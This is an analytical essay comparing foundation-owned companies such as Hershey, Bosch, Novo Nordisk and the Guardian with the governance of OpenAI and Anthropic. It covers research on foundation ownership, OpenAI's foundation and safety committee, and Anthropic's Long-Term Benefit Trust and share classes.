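# Why foundation-owned companies such as Hershey, Bosch, Novo Nordisk and the Guardian are a limited guide for governing frontier AI developers

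## What is a foundation-owned company, and why are AI developers compared with one?

A foundation-owned company is a business in which a charity, foundation or trust holds the controlling votes. It competes like any other firm and may have ordinary shareholders, but they cannot outvote the controlling body, which scholars call an industrial foundation or enterprise foundation. The form is most common in northern Europe, where examples include the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture chain Ikea. The examples that come up most often in debates about artificial intelligence are the Pennsylvania chocolate maker Hershey, the German engineering group Bosch, the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the British newspaper the Guardian.

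AI developers are compared with foundation-owned companies because two leading developers have borrowed part of the design. A charity named the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that helps choose its directors. The idea in both cases is that a body with a public mission and no investors of its own to satisfy can hold a company to that mission even when it conflicts with making money. The older foundation-owned companies look like evidence that such an arrangement can last for generations, but the strength of that evidence depends on how they work and why they lasted.

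### From charter to managers

*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) describes how a foundation comes to control a company in Denmark. A founder donates shares in the company to a new foundation and writes a charter that sets out the foundation's purpose. The founder cannot take the shares back. Most charters combine a business goal, to preserve and develop the company, with a charitable one, which the company's dividends pay for.

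A board runs the foundation. Because the foundation has no owners, board members owe their legal duty to its charter. The board controls the operating company, which employs the staff and sells the products, by voting the foundation's shares to choose the company's directors. Those directors appoint the chief executive and oversee the managers. Thomsen writes that, at a minimum, the foundation picks directors and approves large mergers and new issues of shares. Typically it also wants to approve the overall strategy and the choice of chief executive.

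In an ordinary listed company, investors elect the directors. If the directors do badly, investors can vote them out or sell their shares to a bidder who will. A foundation board usually chooses its own members, so when one leaves, the rest pick the successor. Outsiders cannot vote the members out or buy the company without their consent. This protects the company's mission from impatient shareholders, but it also protects a poor board. Thomsen reports that Danish foundations whose boards choose their own members performed no differently from those whose members outsiders appoint, and if anything did slightly better. This gives little support to the fear that self-appointed boards become lax.

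Public regulators provide some of the oversight that investors provide at other companies. Denmark's Foundation Authority checks whether foundation boards obey the law and their charters. Foundations need its approval to change their charters or to make extraordinary business decisions that might endanger their purpose. It can also replace a board, though it rarely does. It has no power to overrule ordinary business decisions.

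American law has mostly discouraged foundation ownership of companies. Since 1969 a private foundation, roughly a charity that depends on one donor or a small group, has faced penalty taxes if it and its insiders hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The tax starts at 10% of the value of the excess and rises to 200% if the foundation keeps it. The rule doesn't apply to the Hershey Trust because the trust belongs to a different tax category, according to *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by the legal scholars Eldar and Ørberg. Nor does it apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is a public charity despite its name. Partly because of this rule, the United States has hardly any other foundation-owned companies, so people who want an American precedent for OpenAI turn to Hershey.

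Foundations also differ in how separate they are from the companies they own. The two boards may have the same members or none in common. Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann call this separation "managerial distance". It matters for any claim that a foundation acts as a check on its company, because directors who sit on both boards can hardly check themselves.

### Four precedents

The four companies have less in common than a list of their names suggests.

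| Company | Who controls it | Controller's share of equity | Controller's share of votes | Purpose | Outside investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hershey | Hershey Trust | About 28% | About 80% | A free boarding school for children from low-income families | Yes, through the stock market |
| Bosch | An industrial trust, separate from the charity | Almost none; the charitable foundation has about 94% | About 93% | Continuity of the company; dividends for charity | None from the stock market; the founding family has a small stake |
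| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | About 28% | About 77% | Stable ownership of the company; grants for research and humanitarian work | Yes, through the stock market |
| The Guardian | Scott Trust | 100% | 100% | The newspaper's independence | None |

Milton Hershey put his chocolate company into a charitable trust in 1918, and the company sold shares to the public in 1927. The trust owns 28% of the company and holds 80% of the votes, according to *From Chocolate to ChatGPT*, a November 2025 essay by the anthropologist Kurie, who grew up in the town and wrote a book about the trust. The trust can control the company with a minority stake because its Class B shares carry ten votes each, while common shares carry one. The Hershey Company's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 148.1 million common shares and 54.6 million Class B shares in February 2026. The trust company held nearly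 all of the Class B shares in March 2024, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at THE HERSHEY COMPANY*, a shareholder resolution on the website of PRI, an investor network. Class B therefore carries 546 million of the 694 million votes, or 78.7% of the votes on 26.9% of the shares, which is close to Kurie's rounded figures.

Novo Nordisk uses the same arrangement. Its foundation holds the high-vote shares through an investment company, Novo Holdings, and the public buys ordinary shares. The foundation funds medical research, education and humanitarian causes.

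Bosch is unusual because it separates equity from voting control. Its charitable foundation owns nearly all of the equity but has no votes, which belong to a separate trust with almost no equity. Thomsen traces the split to tax policy in the state of Baden-Württemberg, which exempts a foundation from tax only if it stays out of the management of its company. Bosch is therefore not an example of a charity steering a business.

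The Scott Trust owns the whole of the Guardian's parent company and exists to keep the newspaper independent. This purpose is the closest of the four to what OpenAI and Anthropic say about themselves, because the product itself carries out the mission. At Hershey and Novo Nordisk, the charitable purpose is mostly served by using profits to fund something else, such as a school or research grants.

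Of the four companies, only Hershey and Novo Nordisk have significant outside ownership. The Guardian's mission concerns its product, but it has no outside investors. None of the four has had to defend a mission about its product while sharing ownership with investors who want a return, as the AI developers are trying to do.

### What research finds

Thomsen reports that the evidence does not support the theory that foundation-owned companies should do badly. The theory predicts this because nobody at the top grows rich if the business does well, no bidder can take it over if it does badly, and the foundation often keeps much of its wealth in a single firm. Much of the evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers have enough of these companies to study. Thomsen estimates that they account for 5% of employment there and 70% of the value of the stock market.

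*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 other limited companies, using records from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that a foundation-owned firm had a 30% chance of lasting beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other firms. The study counted a firm as lost if it went bankrupt or disappeared in a merger. Foundations seldom sell their companies, so part of the gap follows from the form of ownership itself.

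A bigger difficulty is that foundations tend to receive companies that have already succeeded. A founder often gives the company to a foundation late in life or by will, perhaps 30 years after starting it. Firms that failed before then were never given to a foundation, so they lower the survival rate of the comparison group. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this and partly check for it by looking only at firms that had reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, 80% of the ordinary firms had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned firms, so early failures cannot explain the whole difference in survival.

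It leaves other explanations open, though. Founders presumably choose a foundation when it suits the company, so a company's patience may be a reason for foundation ownership rather than a result of it. Foundation-owned firms were also much larger, averaging 817 employees compared with 38 for the average firm. Family firms are a fairer comparison. After adjusting for size, industry and profit, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between foundation-owned and family-owned firms in the rate of closures and mergers.

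The results on profit are more mixed than those on survival. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), a draft, is the most favourable recent study. It covers 296 listed firms, 97 of them foundation-owned, between 2001 and 2020, and matches firms by industry and size. Return on assets, measured here as a year's operating profit before depreciation divided by total assets, was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher in the foundation-owned firms, a large gap given the comparison group's average of 10%. The stock market also valued foundation-owned firms more highly relative to their assets.

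Schröder and Thomsen take the selection problem seriously. They argue that the foundations in the sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, that few founders can see that far ahead, and that unusually high profits normally fade within about five years. This is a good reply to the suspicion that founders picked winners, but a weaker one to the suspicion that only the winners stayed in the sample. The data begin in 2001, so a foundation that sold a struggling company in the 1980s would not appear in them, and the 44-year average covers only foundations that kept their stakes long enough to be included.

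Older studies, which Thomsen's review collects, pull in several directions:

- Among all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, returns on assets were lower than in other companies. The large ones beat other large firms, while the small ones lagged behind other small firms.
- In Germany, foundation-owned firms had a significantly lower return on equity than firms of the same size and industry. They also borrowed less and took less risk, which may account for part of the difference.
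- When listed German firms announced that a foundation was reducing its stake, share prices rose (22 cases). When a foundation was increasing its stake, prices did not fall significantly (30 cases).

Johan Kuhn and Thomsen came closest to a clean test when they compared Danish firms that changed to foundation ownership with similar firms that did not. They found no significant effect on performance after the change. If foundation ownership itself made companies more profitable, the firms that changed should have shown some improvement. The safest reading of the whole literature is that foundation ownership does not ruin good companies, though nobody has shown that it makes companies good.

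Foundation ownership also does not work everywhere. Charitable foundations own or control a large part of Italy's banking sector, and local politicians dominate many of their boards. Thomsen cites findings that these banks had more bad loans and thinner capital than others. He concludes that the model depends on a climate of good governance, a condition that is easy to overlook when looking at Danish survival rates.

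Borrowing and growth show a more consistent pattern. In the Danish survival study, the owners' own capital made up 52% of assets in foundation-owned firms and 42% in others. After adjustment for size, profit and industry, the gap was 11 percentage points against all firms, 8 against large firms and 6 against family firms. A company with less debt is more likely to survive a bad year but has less money to expand. Foundations are wary of selling new shares instead, because this causes dilution, a fall in the existing owner's percentage stake.

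A drawback of foundation ownership is slower growth. Danish foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year from 2000 to 2012, while other firms grew by 6.7%. In *Foundation ownership and firm growth*, Block and Fathollahi (2022) matched 204 foundation-owned firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with 204 others and followed their sales through the 2010s. Sales grew 2.33% a year less at the foundation-owned firms, although the number of employees grew at about the same pace. The gap was widest among the fastest-growing firms. Block and Fathollahi's explanation is that very fast growth strains cash and threatens the company's survival, a risk that foundations exist to avoid.

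Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership does not suit every company, and that it requires a business able to pay for much of its expansion out of its own cash flow. This is probably the most useful finding in the literature for anyone who wants to apply the model to AI.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed after publication, in *Corrigendum*, that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the research project behind the survival study. Schröder and Thomsen had similar backing. There is no obvious reason to distrust the results, since several are unflattering to foundations. But much of this literature comes from one circle of researchers in Copenhagen, so replication by others would be useful.

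### Who draws the comparison, and what they conclude

Not everyone who compares AI developers with these companies means it as praise. Kurie's essay, the fullest treatment of Hershey and OpenAI, is closer to a warning. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public benefit. The OpenAI Foundation ended up with about 26% of the equity, then worth roughly $130 billion on paper, and special rights to appoint and remove the company's directors. Kurie sees the same structure at Hershey, where a charity owns a minority of the shares but firmly controls the board.

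Kurie draws two lessons from the comparison. First, a charity's control of a company is voluntary and lasts only as long as the people who run the charity choose to keep it. Hershey's own trustees tried to sell in 2002, and only public protest and a state attorney general stopped them. Second, having a charity at the top lets the state intervene. Ordinary companies answer mainly to shareholders and markets, whereas an attorney general can go to court to hold a charity to its purpose. Kurie therefore expects OpenAI's mission to depend heavily on officials in California and on the campaigners who press them. On this reading, Hershey's trust stayed in control partly because outsiders intervened, so its example gives little support for relying on a charity's board alone to protect the mission.

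The more hopeful comparison is with Novo Nordisk. Kurie also thinks OpenAI's structure most resembles the foundations of northern Europe, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other observers have made the same comparison. The model is attractive because a successful company makes its foundation immensely rich, and the foundation spends the money on science and health. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, has defended the new structure in similar terms, arguing that the foundation's stake grows with the company's success and pays for its philanthropy.

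Critics in the same article reply that the Novo Nordisk Foundation has an independent board and makes large, predictable grants, while the OpenAI Foundation shares all but one of its directors with the company. This slightly overstates the difference, because the chair of the Novo Nordisk Foundation also became chair of Novo Nordisk in November 2025, but sharing a chair is still much less overlap than sharing nearly every director.

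Eldar and Ørberg also see the resemblance, and they attribute it to the 2025 restructuring. In a 2026 opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, they argue that the OpenAI Foundation now looks like the owners of Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Carlsberg, and that this frees the company to compete harder for profit. Before the restructuring, the charity's main job was to govern how the company developed AI. Now it can also do good by giving money away, as Danish foundations do. They contrast this with Anthropic, whose governance they consider more centred on its mission, according to Copenhagen Business School's *New op-ed in Bloomberg Law on AI Governance and Role of Foundations*. If they are right, the precedent becomes less useful for judging whether a foundation can keep a dangerous technology safe as OpenAI grows more like Novo Nordisk,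 because Novo Nordisk's foundation mainly has a different job.

The precedents show that a charity can control a large and profitable company for a very long time. Five differences determine how much of that applies to AI.

- Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, need outside capital on a scale that can dilute a controlling body's stake or hand investors leverage over it.
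- Their staff are scarce and mobile enough to threaten a board with leaving together.
- Their partners may hold compute, the chips and data centres that models need, along with rights to the technology itself.
- Their crises can run their course in days, while foundation boards have made their name by patience.
- The harm from a bad decision could fall on people who have never worked for the company, invested in it or bought anything from it.

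## Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic?

The OpenAI Foundation chooses every director of OpenAI. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders control the vote for the other three. Neither company copied the usual foundation-owned form, in which one body holds most of the votes on everything. OpenAI arrived at its present structure after trying and failing to end its charity's control. Anthropic has been a business from the start and chose its structure deliberately.

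### How OpenAI's charity kept control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors and capped their returns. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary and chose its own members, without a vote by investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end this arrangement. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation and run the whole business. The charity would receive shares in it and use them to fund causes such as health care, education and science. It would have been one of the richest charities in the world, but it would no longer have governed how OpenAI developed AI. The plan was meant to attract capital, and SoftBank later made part of its investment conditional on a restructuring.

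OpenAI planned for its charity to exchange control of the company for shares. Control of a leading AI developer was arguably the charity's most valuable asset, and state attorneys general oversee what charities do with their assets. The charity is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control.

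In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that OpenAI had difficulty curbing its controlling body in 2025 because the company had grown out of a charity that Delaware and California regulate. On this account, the charity remained at the top of OpenAI more because of regulators than because of the strength of its own board, which had agreed to the December plan.

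The charity, now named the OpenAI Foundation, kept its right to choose the company's directors after the restructuring that took effect in October 2025. According to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the right covers every seat on the board. This right does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake.

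The other shareholders have a limited right to remove directors, which they might use to punish a board that had angered them. They could not use it to put their own people on the board, because the Foundation appoints every director. Fried and Reiter therefore class OpenAI's controlling body as "fully insulated", meaning that investors have no way to take away its power.

### The power to halt a release

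Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, but OpenAI's charter says its directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. They therefore may not use high profits to justify approving a dangerous release.

This duty is unusually strong, but its reach depends on what counts as a safety or security question. Releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon clearly counts. Moving computing power from safety research to a new product is harder to classify, and directors who wanted to weigh the profits would have a reason to call it a commercial decision.

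The agreement with California also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee legal authority. The committee can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures. It can also halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds, so besides enforcing the existing rules, it can stop a release because it thinks they are too weak.

Releases do not ordinarily need the committee's approval, however. According to Stokel-Walker, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can intervene to hold back a release, but if it does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands. Its members also depend on the company for much of the information they would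 need to object.

They are also not very separate from the company. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. But after the restructuring, every other Foundation director, including any on the committee, was also a director of the business whose releases the committee was supposed to check.

In September 2026, the Foundation added some separation between its board and the company's by appointing as a director Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. This is a sensible arrangement for a monitor, because he hears what the company's directors hear without sharing their responsibility for its profits. But the two Foundation directors who are not also company directors cannot outvote those who sit on both boards.

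Ellen Aprill, a charity law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the October conditions protect the mission better than the earlier proposals, under which the charity would mainly have made grants. But Aprill worries about the shared directors, for whom "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Aprill also points out that OpenAI does not have to publish much about its governance, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well it works.

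The conditions could also change, because the attorneys general who insisted on the Foundation's control could agree to loosen it. Fried told Fortune (2026) that it would be no surprise to see OpenAI ask them to modify the agreement if the company's structure made it difficult to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### Anthropic's Trust and its five classes of shares

Anthropic's controlling body is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The trust has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic created a special class of stock for it, called Class T, when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

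Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms renewable without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus for the company's November 2026 stock market listing. They must give advance notice to the board committee that handles nominations. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders had been involved in choosing the first trustees. Frazier thought this might help to preserve the mission or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

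Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before the listing, sets out five classes of shares:

- **Class A** is the stock that the public can buy. Each share has one vote and a claim on profits.
- **Class E** goes to employees other than the co-founders. It has no claim on profits and votes only on "certain limited matters".
- **Class F** is a single share with no claim on profits. It belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters.
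- **Class N** has the same claim on profits as Class A but no vote, except where the law requires one. Its holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.
- **Class T** is the Trust's single share. It has no claim on profits and no general vote, but it elects and removes a majority of the directors.

When the founders agree, their share lets them decide the general vote, however the public votes. The general vote elects three of the seven directors and settles most other shareholder questions. The Trust's share lets it elect the other four directors but gives it no say in the general vote.

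The founders' control has little to do with how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. Based on these figures, the seven founders together own roughly 10% of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of that stake, but this would not affect the Class F share or its 50.1%, which new stock issues cannot dilute either.

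Two provisions limit the founders' power. If no majority of them agrees on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company.

The Class A shareholders would then control the general vote, but the Trust would still elect its four directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, adds that the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Companies have traditionally used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a bidder cannot replace the whole board at one annual meeting. At Anthropic, a bidder could not win a board majority through the general vote as long as the Trust kept its rights.

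### How much the Trust's majority is worth

With a majority of four out of seven, the Trust's directors could in principle outvote the rest of the board and replace the chief executive, but the Trust's position has been weaker in practice.

Directors chosen by the Trust first became a majority of Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The business ethicist Kingston takes this date from Anthropic's announcement. Another of the Trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the Trust had still not filled his seat in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the charter as it stood before the listing. This left a board of six, split evenly between the Trust's directors and the others, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The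 Trust exists to check the company's leaders, but it went about five months without a majority, and no outsider could make it fill the seat sooner.

Zinner also notes that filling one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. If someone outside the Trust must give that approval, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors, less than a majority.

The trustees influence Anthropic mainly through the directors they choose. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trustees can give advice but have no authority over daily management or strategy. The Swiss magazine Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the Trust can stop company decisions. Both accounts can be true if the Trust stops decisions through the board. The charter that loops analysed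 entitled the Trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. This gives the trustees time to press their directors to object, but does not let them veto the action themselves.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both chosen by the Trust. Yet Frazier found nothing explicit in the prospectus on who has the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer on this point because a named committee has written power to halt such a release.

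Anthropic's trustees are better separated from the business than OpenAI's Foundation is. They are not directors of the company and have no financial stake in it, while the Foundation is largely the same group of people as OpenAI's board. But the Foundation has a strong, explicit veto and the trustees' power is more indirect, so it isn't obvious which arrangement is better. The veto is of little use if the Foundation would never want to use it. Anthropic's trustees, though independent, can do little if they must rely on directors who disagree with them.

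There is some doubt about whether the trustees are the right people for the job. Lichtenberg lists the four who were serving in October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

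Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems to fit the four trustees' careers, even though AI safety comes first in the company's own list of expertise that trustees should have. Whether this is a fault depends on the Trust's job. Choosing sound directors takes judgement about people, which all four presumably have, but recognising that a model is too dangerous to release takes technical knowledge or very good advice.

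Because the Trust controls a majority of Anthropic's board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee, which receives notice of new trustees.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic has always given a large majority of its stockholders a way around the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique from the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes the legal scholar John Morley and colleagues, who described this power as "a kind of failsafe". The critique objected that Anthropic had not published the details. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked.

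A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, partly answered the complaint by examining the charter then in force. Changing the Trust's rights in the charter required a special shareholder vote and the agreement of at least 75% of the board, or four of five directors. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of them would have had to agree to weaken it. This was good protection against changes to the charter, but according to the post, shareholders might be able to change the Trust through the trust agreement, which is a separate document.

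In May 2026, Fried and Reiter described the override as a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors dismiss the trustees, though they noted that the full details were not public. They therefore called Anthropic's trustees only "partly insulated", in contrast to OpenAI's Foundation. They thought the switch limits the harm trustees can do to investors but also makes the trustees less able to pursue the mission.

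The charter that loops examined in October had no provision for shareholders to override the Trust. It did allow the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, which would end the Trust's power over the board, but only with the consent of the Trust and large majorities of several other share classes. This led loops to infer that the real override must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

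The listing changed who could overrule the Trust, so Fried and Reiter's account needs correcting. They described this as a power for investors, whom they define as people who buy shares mainly for the financial return, but it now looks more like a power for insiders. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, the founders and employees hold this power together. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the listing, by Zinner's account, but their Class N shares have no general vote.

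The Class E shares probably exist because of the employees' part in this. Many employees already own ordinary stock, but their votes are counted with the public's and have little effect against the founders' 50.1%. A separate class lets employees vote as a group on the matters reserved for them. Popular AI calls these matters "specified protections", which would fit a vote on the Trust's powers.

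The prospectus's cover page gives no thresholds for an override and refers readers to later sections on governance and stock. The thresholds determine how hard an override would be. If it took only a bare majority of Class E votes, a popular group of founders could probably win one in a dispute with the trustees, whereas an 85% threshold would let a fairly small minority of worried employees protect the Trust.

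The case for giving insiders the override is that trustees can make mistakes too. They answer to nobody, they may misunderstand the technology, and a bad decision by them could ruin the company without making anyone safer. Founders and employees know the work well, and many joined because of the mission. An override that requires both groups' agreement is also harder to abuse than one held by the founders alone. Stokel-Walker reports that any change to Anthropic's structure would need substantial agreement from several parties.

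The case against the override is that the Trust exists partly to check the people who run Anthropic, including two founders who are its chief executive and president. If the Trust's directors tried to replace Dario Amodei, the founders could ask the staff to help them overrule the Trust. The staff would have money at stake, and Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note arguing that employees who receive shares tend to care more about profit than about a company's social mission. The founders' pledge to give away most of their shares weakens their own financial motive, but they may still be reluctant to lose control of a company they built. On balance, the override means that the Trust works best as a check while the founders accept it.

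If the Trust were lost and the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, according to KSL. But those provisions only require the directors to balance the public benefit against other interests, including shareholders' financial interests, and the new holder of the share would choose most of the directors.

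### Beside Hershey and Novo Nordisk

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hershey | Novo Nordisk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling body | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Hershey Trust | Novo Nordisk Foundation |
| Equity held | About 26% | None | About 28% | About 28% |
| Directors appointed | All | Four of seven | A majority, through about 80% of the votes | A majority, through about 77% of the votes |
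| Vetoes | Its safety committee can halt a model's release | Acts through the directors it chooses | Can vote down a merger or sale | Can vote down a merger or sale |
| Directors' duties | Only the mission on safety and security; otherwise balance profit, public benefit and people affected | Balance profit, public benefit and people affected | Serve the company and its shareholders | Serve the company's interests |
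| Who can remove the controlling body | No shareholder; attorneys general can take it to court | Founders and employees together can overrule it, according to Mowshowitz | No shareholder; a court can remove trustees | No shareholder; Denmark's Foundation Authority can replace its board |

OpenAI resembles the two older companies in its finances, because its Foundation gets richer when the company does well. Anthropic is closer to Bosch, whose voting trust also gains little from higher profits. But Bosch's trust holds nearly all the votes, while Anthropic's Trust shares control with the founders.

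Control is simpler at Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where a single body holds most of the general vote and so can choose directors, block a merger and refuse a change to the company's rules. At Anthropic, the founders hold the general vote and would decide most of those questions. Hershey's trust can stop a sale of the company on its own, whereas Anthropic's trustees would need their directors to stop it or the founders to vote against it.

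Anthropic differs most from the precedents in the bottom row. Courts or public officials, who have no stake in the company's profits, can correct a failing controlling body at Hershey, Novo Nordisk and OpenAI, whereas at Anthropic people who work there and own its shares hold that power.

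## Do the controlling body and the investors want the same thing?

At Hershey and Novo Nordisk, the controlling body and the investors mostly want the same thing. The Hershey Trust needs dividends to run its school and the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs them to make grants, so both gain when the company earns more. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exist partly to stop their companies from making money in dangerous ways, so investors may lose money when these bodies do their job. The controlling bodies at the older companies have seldom had a reason to oppose investors, so the long lack of conflict there is weaker evidence than it seems that similar bodies can govern AI developers.

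### Why a charity would want to control a company

Eldar and Ørberg sort companies under nonprofit control into two groups. An "income-generating for-profit" earns money that the nonprofit spends on charitable work elsewhere. A "socially oriented for-profit" carries out the mission through its own business, and the nonprofit controls it to keep it to that mission. They class Hershey, Bosch and Novo Nordisk as income-generating, and Anthropic and pre-2025 OpenAI as socially oriented. Some companies are both. The outdoor clothing maker Patagonia pays its profits to an environmental nonprofit, while a separate trust holds the votes and makes sure the company produces its clothes sustainably.

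A charity that controls a company only for income could instead sell it and buy a wide spread of shares, which standard finance theory recommends as safer. Eldar and Ørberg argue that charities keep control because it provides cash when cash is hardest to find. In a recession, a charity with a spread of shares receives lower dividends and has to sell shares at bad prices if it needs more money. A charity that controls a brewer or an insulin maker can still have the company pay it a dividend. This works only if the company's sales hold up in bad times, which is why so many of these companies own famous consumer brands or patented medicines.

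When the income is less dependable, a charity may do better to sell its shares. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, once owned all of the drug company Wellcome. In the 1980s and 1990s, its trustees struggled to fund the trust's grants while leaving the company enough money for research. The trust sold its last shares to the rival drug maker Glaxo in 1995 and is now funded by a diversified portfolio.

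It makes sense for a nonprofit to control a company when the mission costs money, because owners who wanted only profit would drop it. The nonprofit could try to do the work itself, but running a heavily commercial business might endanger its tax exemption, and it cannot sell shares in itself. AI developers need a company mainly so they can raise capital by selling shares, but the investors who buy those shares expect a return and are the people most likely to undermine the nonprofit's control.

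The two kinds of company also carry different risks. An income company's money may never reach the good cause. A Danish government survey found that 64.4% of enterprise foundations gave nothing away in 1982, and Denmark tightened its law two years later. At a mission company, managers may quietly stop pursuing the mission. This is harder to detect, because a regulator can add up a foundation's grants, but nobody has an agreed way to measure whether an AI company is benefiting humanity.

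### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk may be the wrong comparison

Fried and Reiter ask whether investors in OpenAI should take comfort from Hershey and Novo Nordisk. They think not, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school. They would breach it if they appointed company directors who put other goals ahead of profit. Those directors also have their own duty, under ordinary Delaware company law, to put shareholders first.
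2. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needs a steady supply of dividends for its grants, so it too wants a profitable company.
3. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. Carrying this out may mean giving up a profitable product.
4. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have therefore been calm because little divided the controlling body from the investors. Their record says little about a company where a great deal might.

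Fried and Reiter write with investors in mind, but their argument matters just as much to someone who cares about the mission. If Hershey's trustees have rarely had to choose between profit and their purpose, their example cannot show that trustees would choose the purpose.

The second step needs some correction. Three of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four stated objectives are to support medical research, diabetes work at Danish research hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social purposes. These cost money, so they fit the argument. The other objective, to provide a stable basis for the business and research of Novo Nordisk and related companies, fits less well. Fried and Reiter say the foundation fulfils it simply by keeping control, which deters takeover bids and activist investors. But keeping control can hurt other shareholders, who might have welcomed a bid at a high price.

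This question arose in the 1990s and 2000s, when Novo Nordisk was falling behind competitors and considered mergers with companies including Bayer and Johnson & Johnson. The foundation refused to give up control without clear evidence that a sale would leave it significantly better off. Novo Nordisk kept working on GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, which several rivals had abandoned, and eventually produced Ozempic and Wegovy. Shareholders did extremely well, though nobody could have promised them that at the time.

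So a foundation and its investors can disagree about something as large as whether to sell the company. But Eldar and Ørberg point out that both sides want profits, so such disagreements tend to be about when to take them. The foundation was not asking Novo Nordisk to withhold a lucrative drug for the public's sake. Fried and Reiter's point still holds if it is amended to allow for disagreements about timing.

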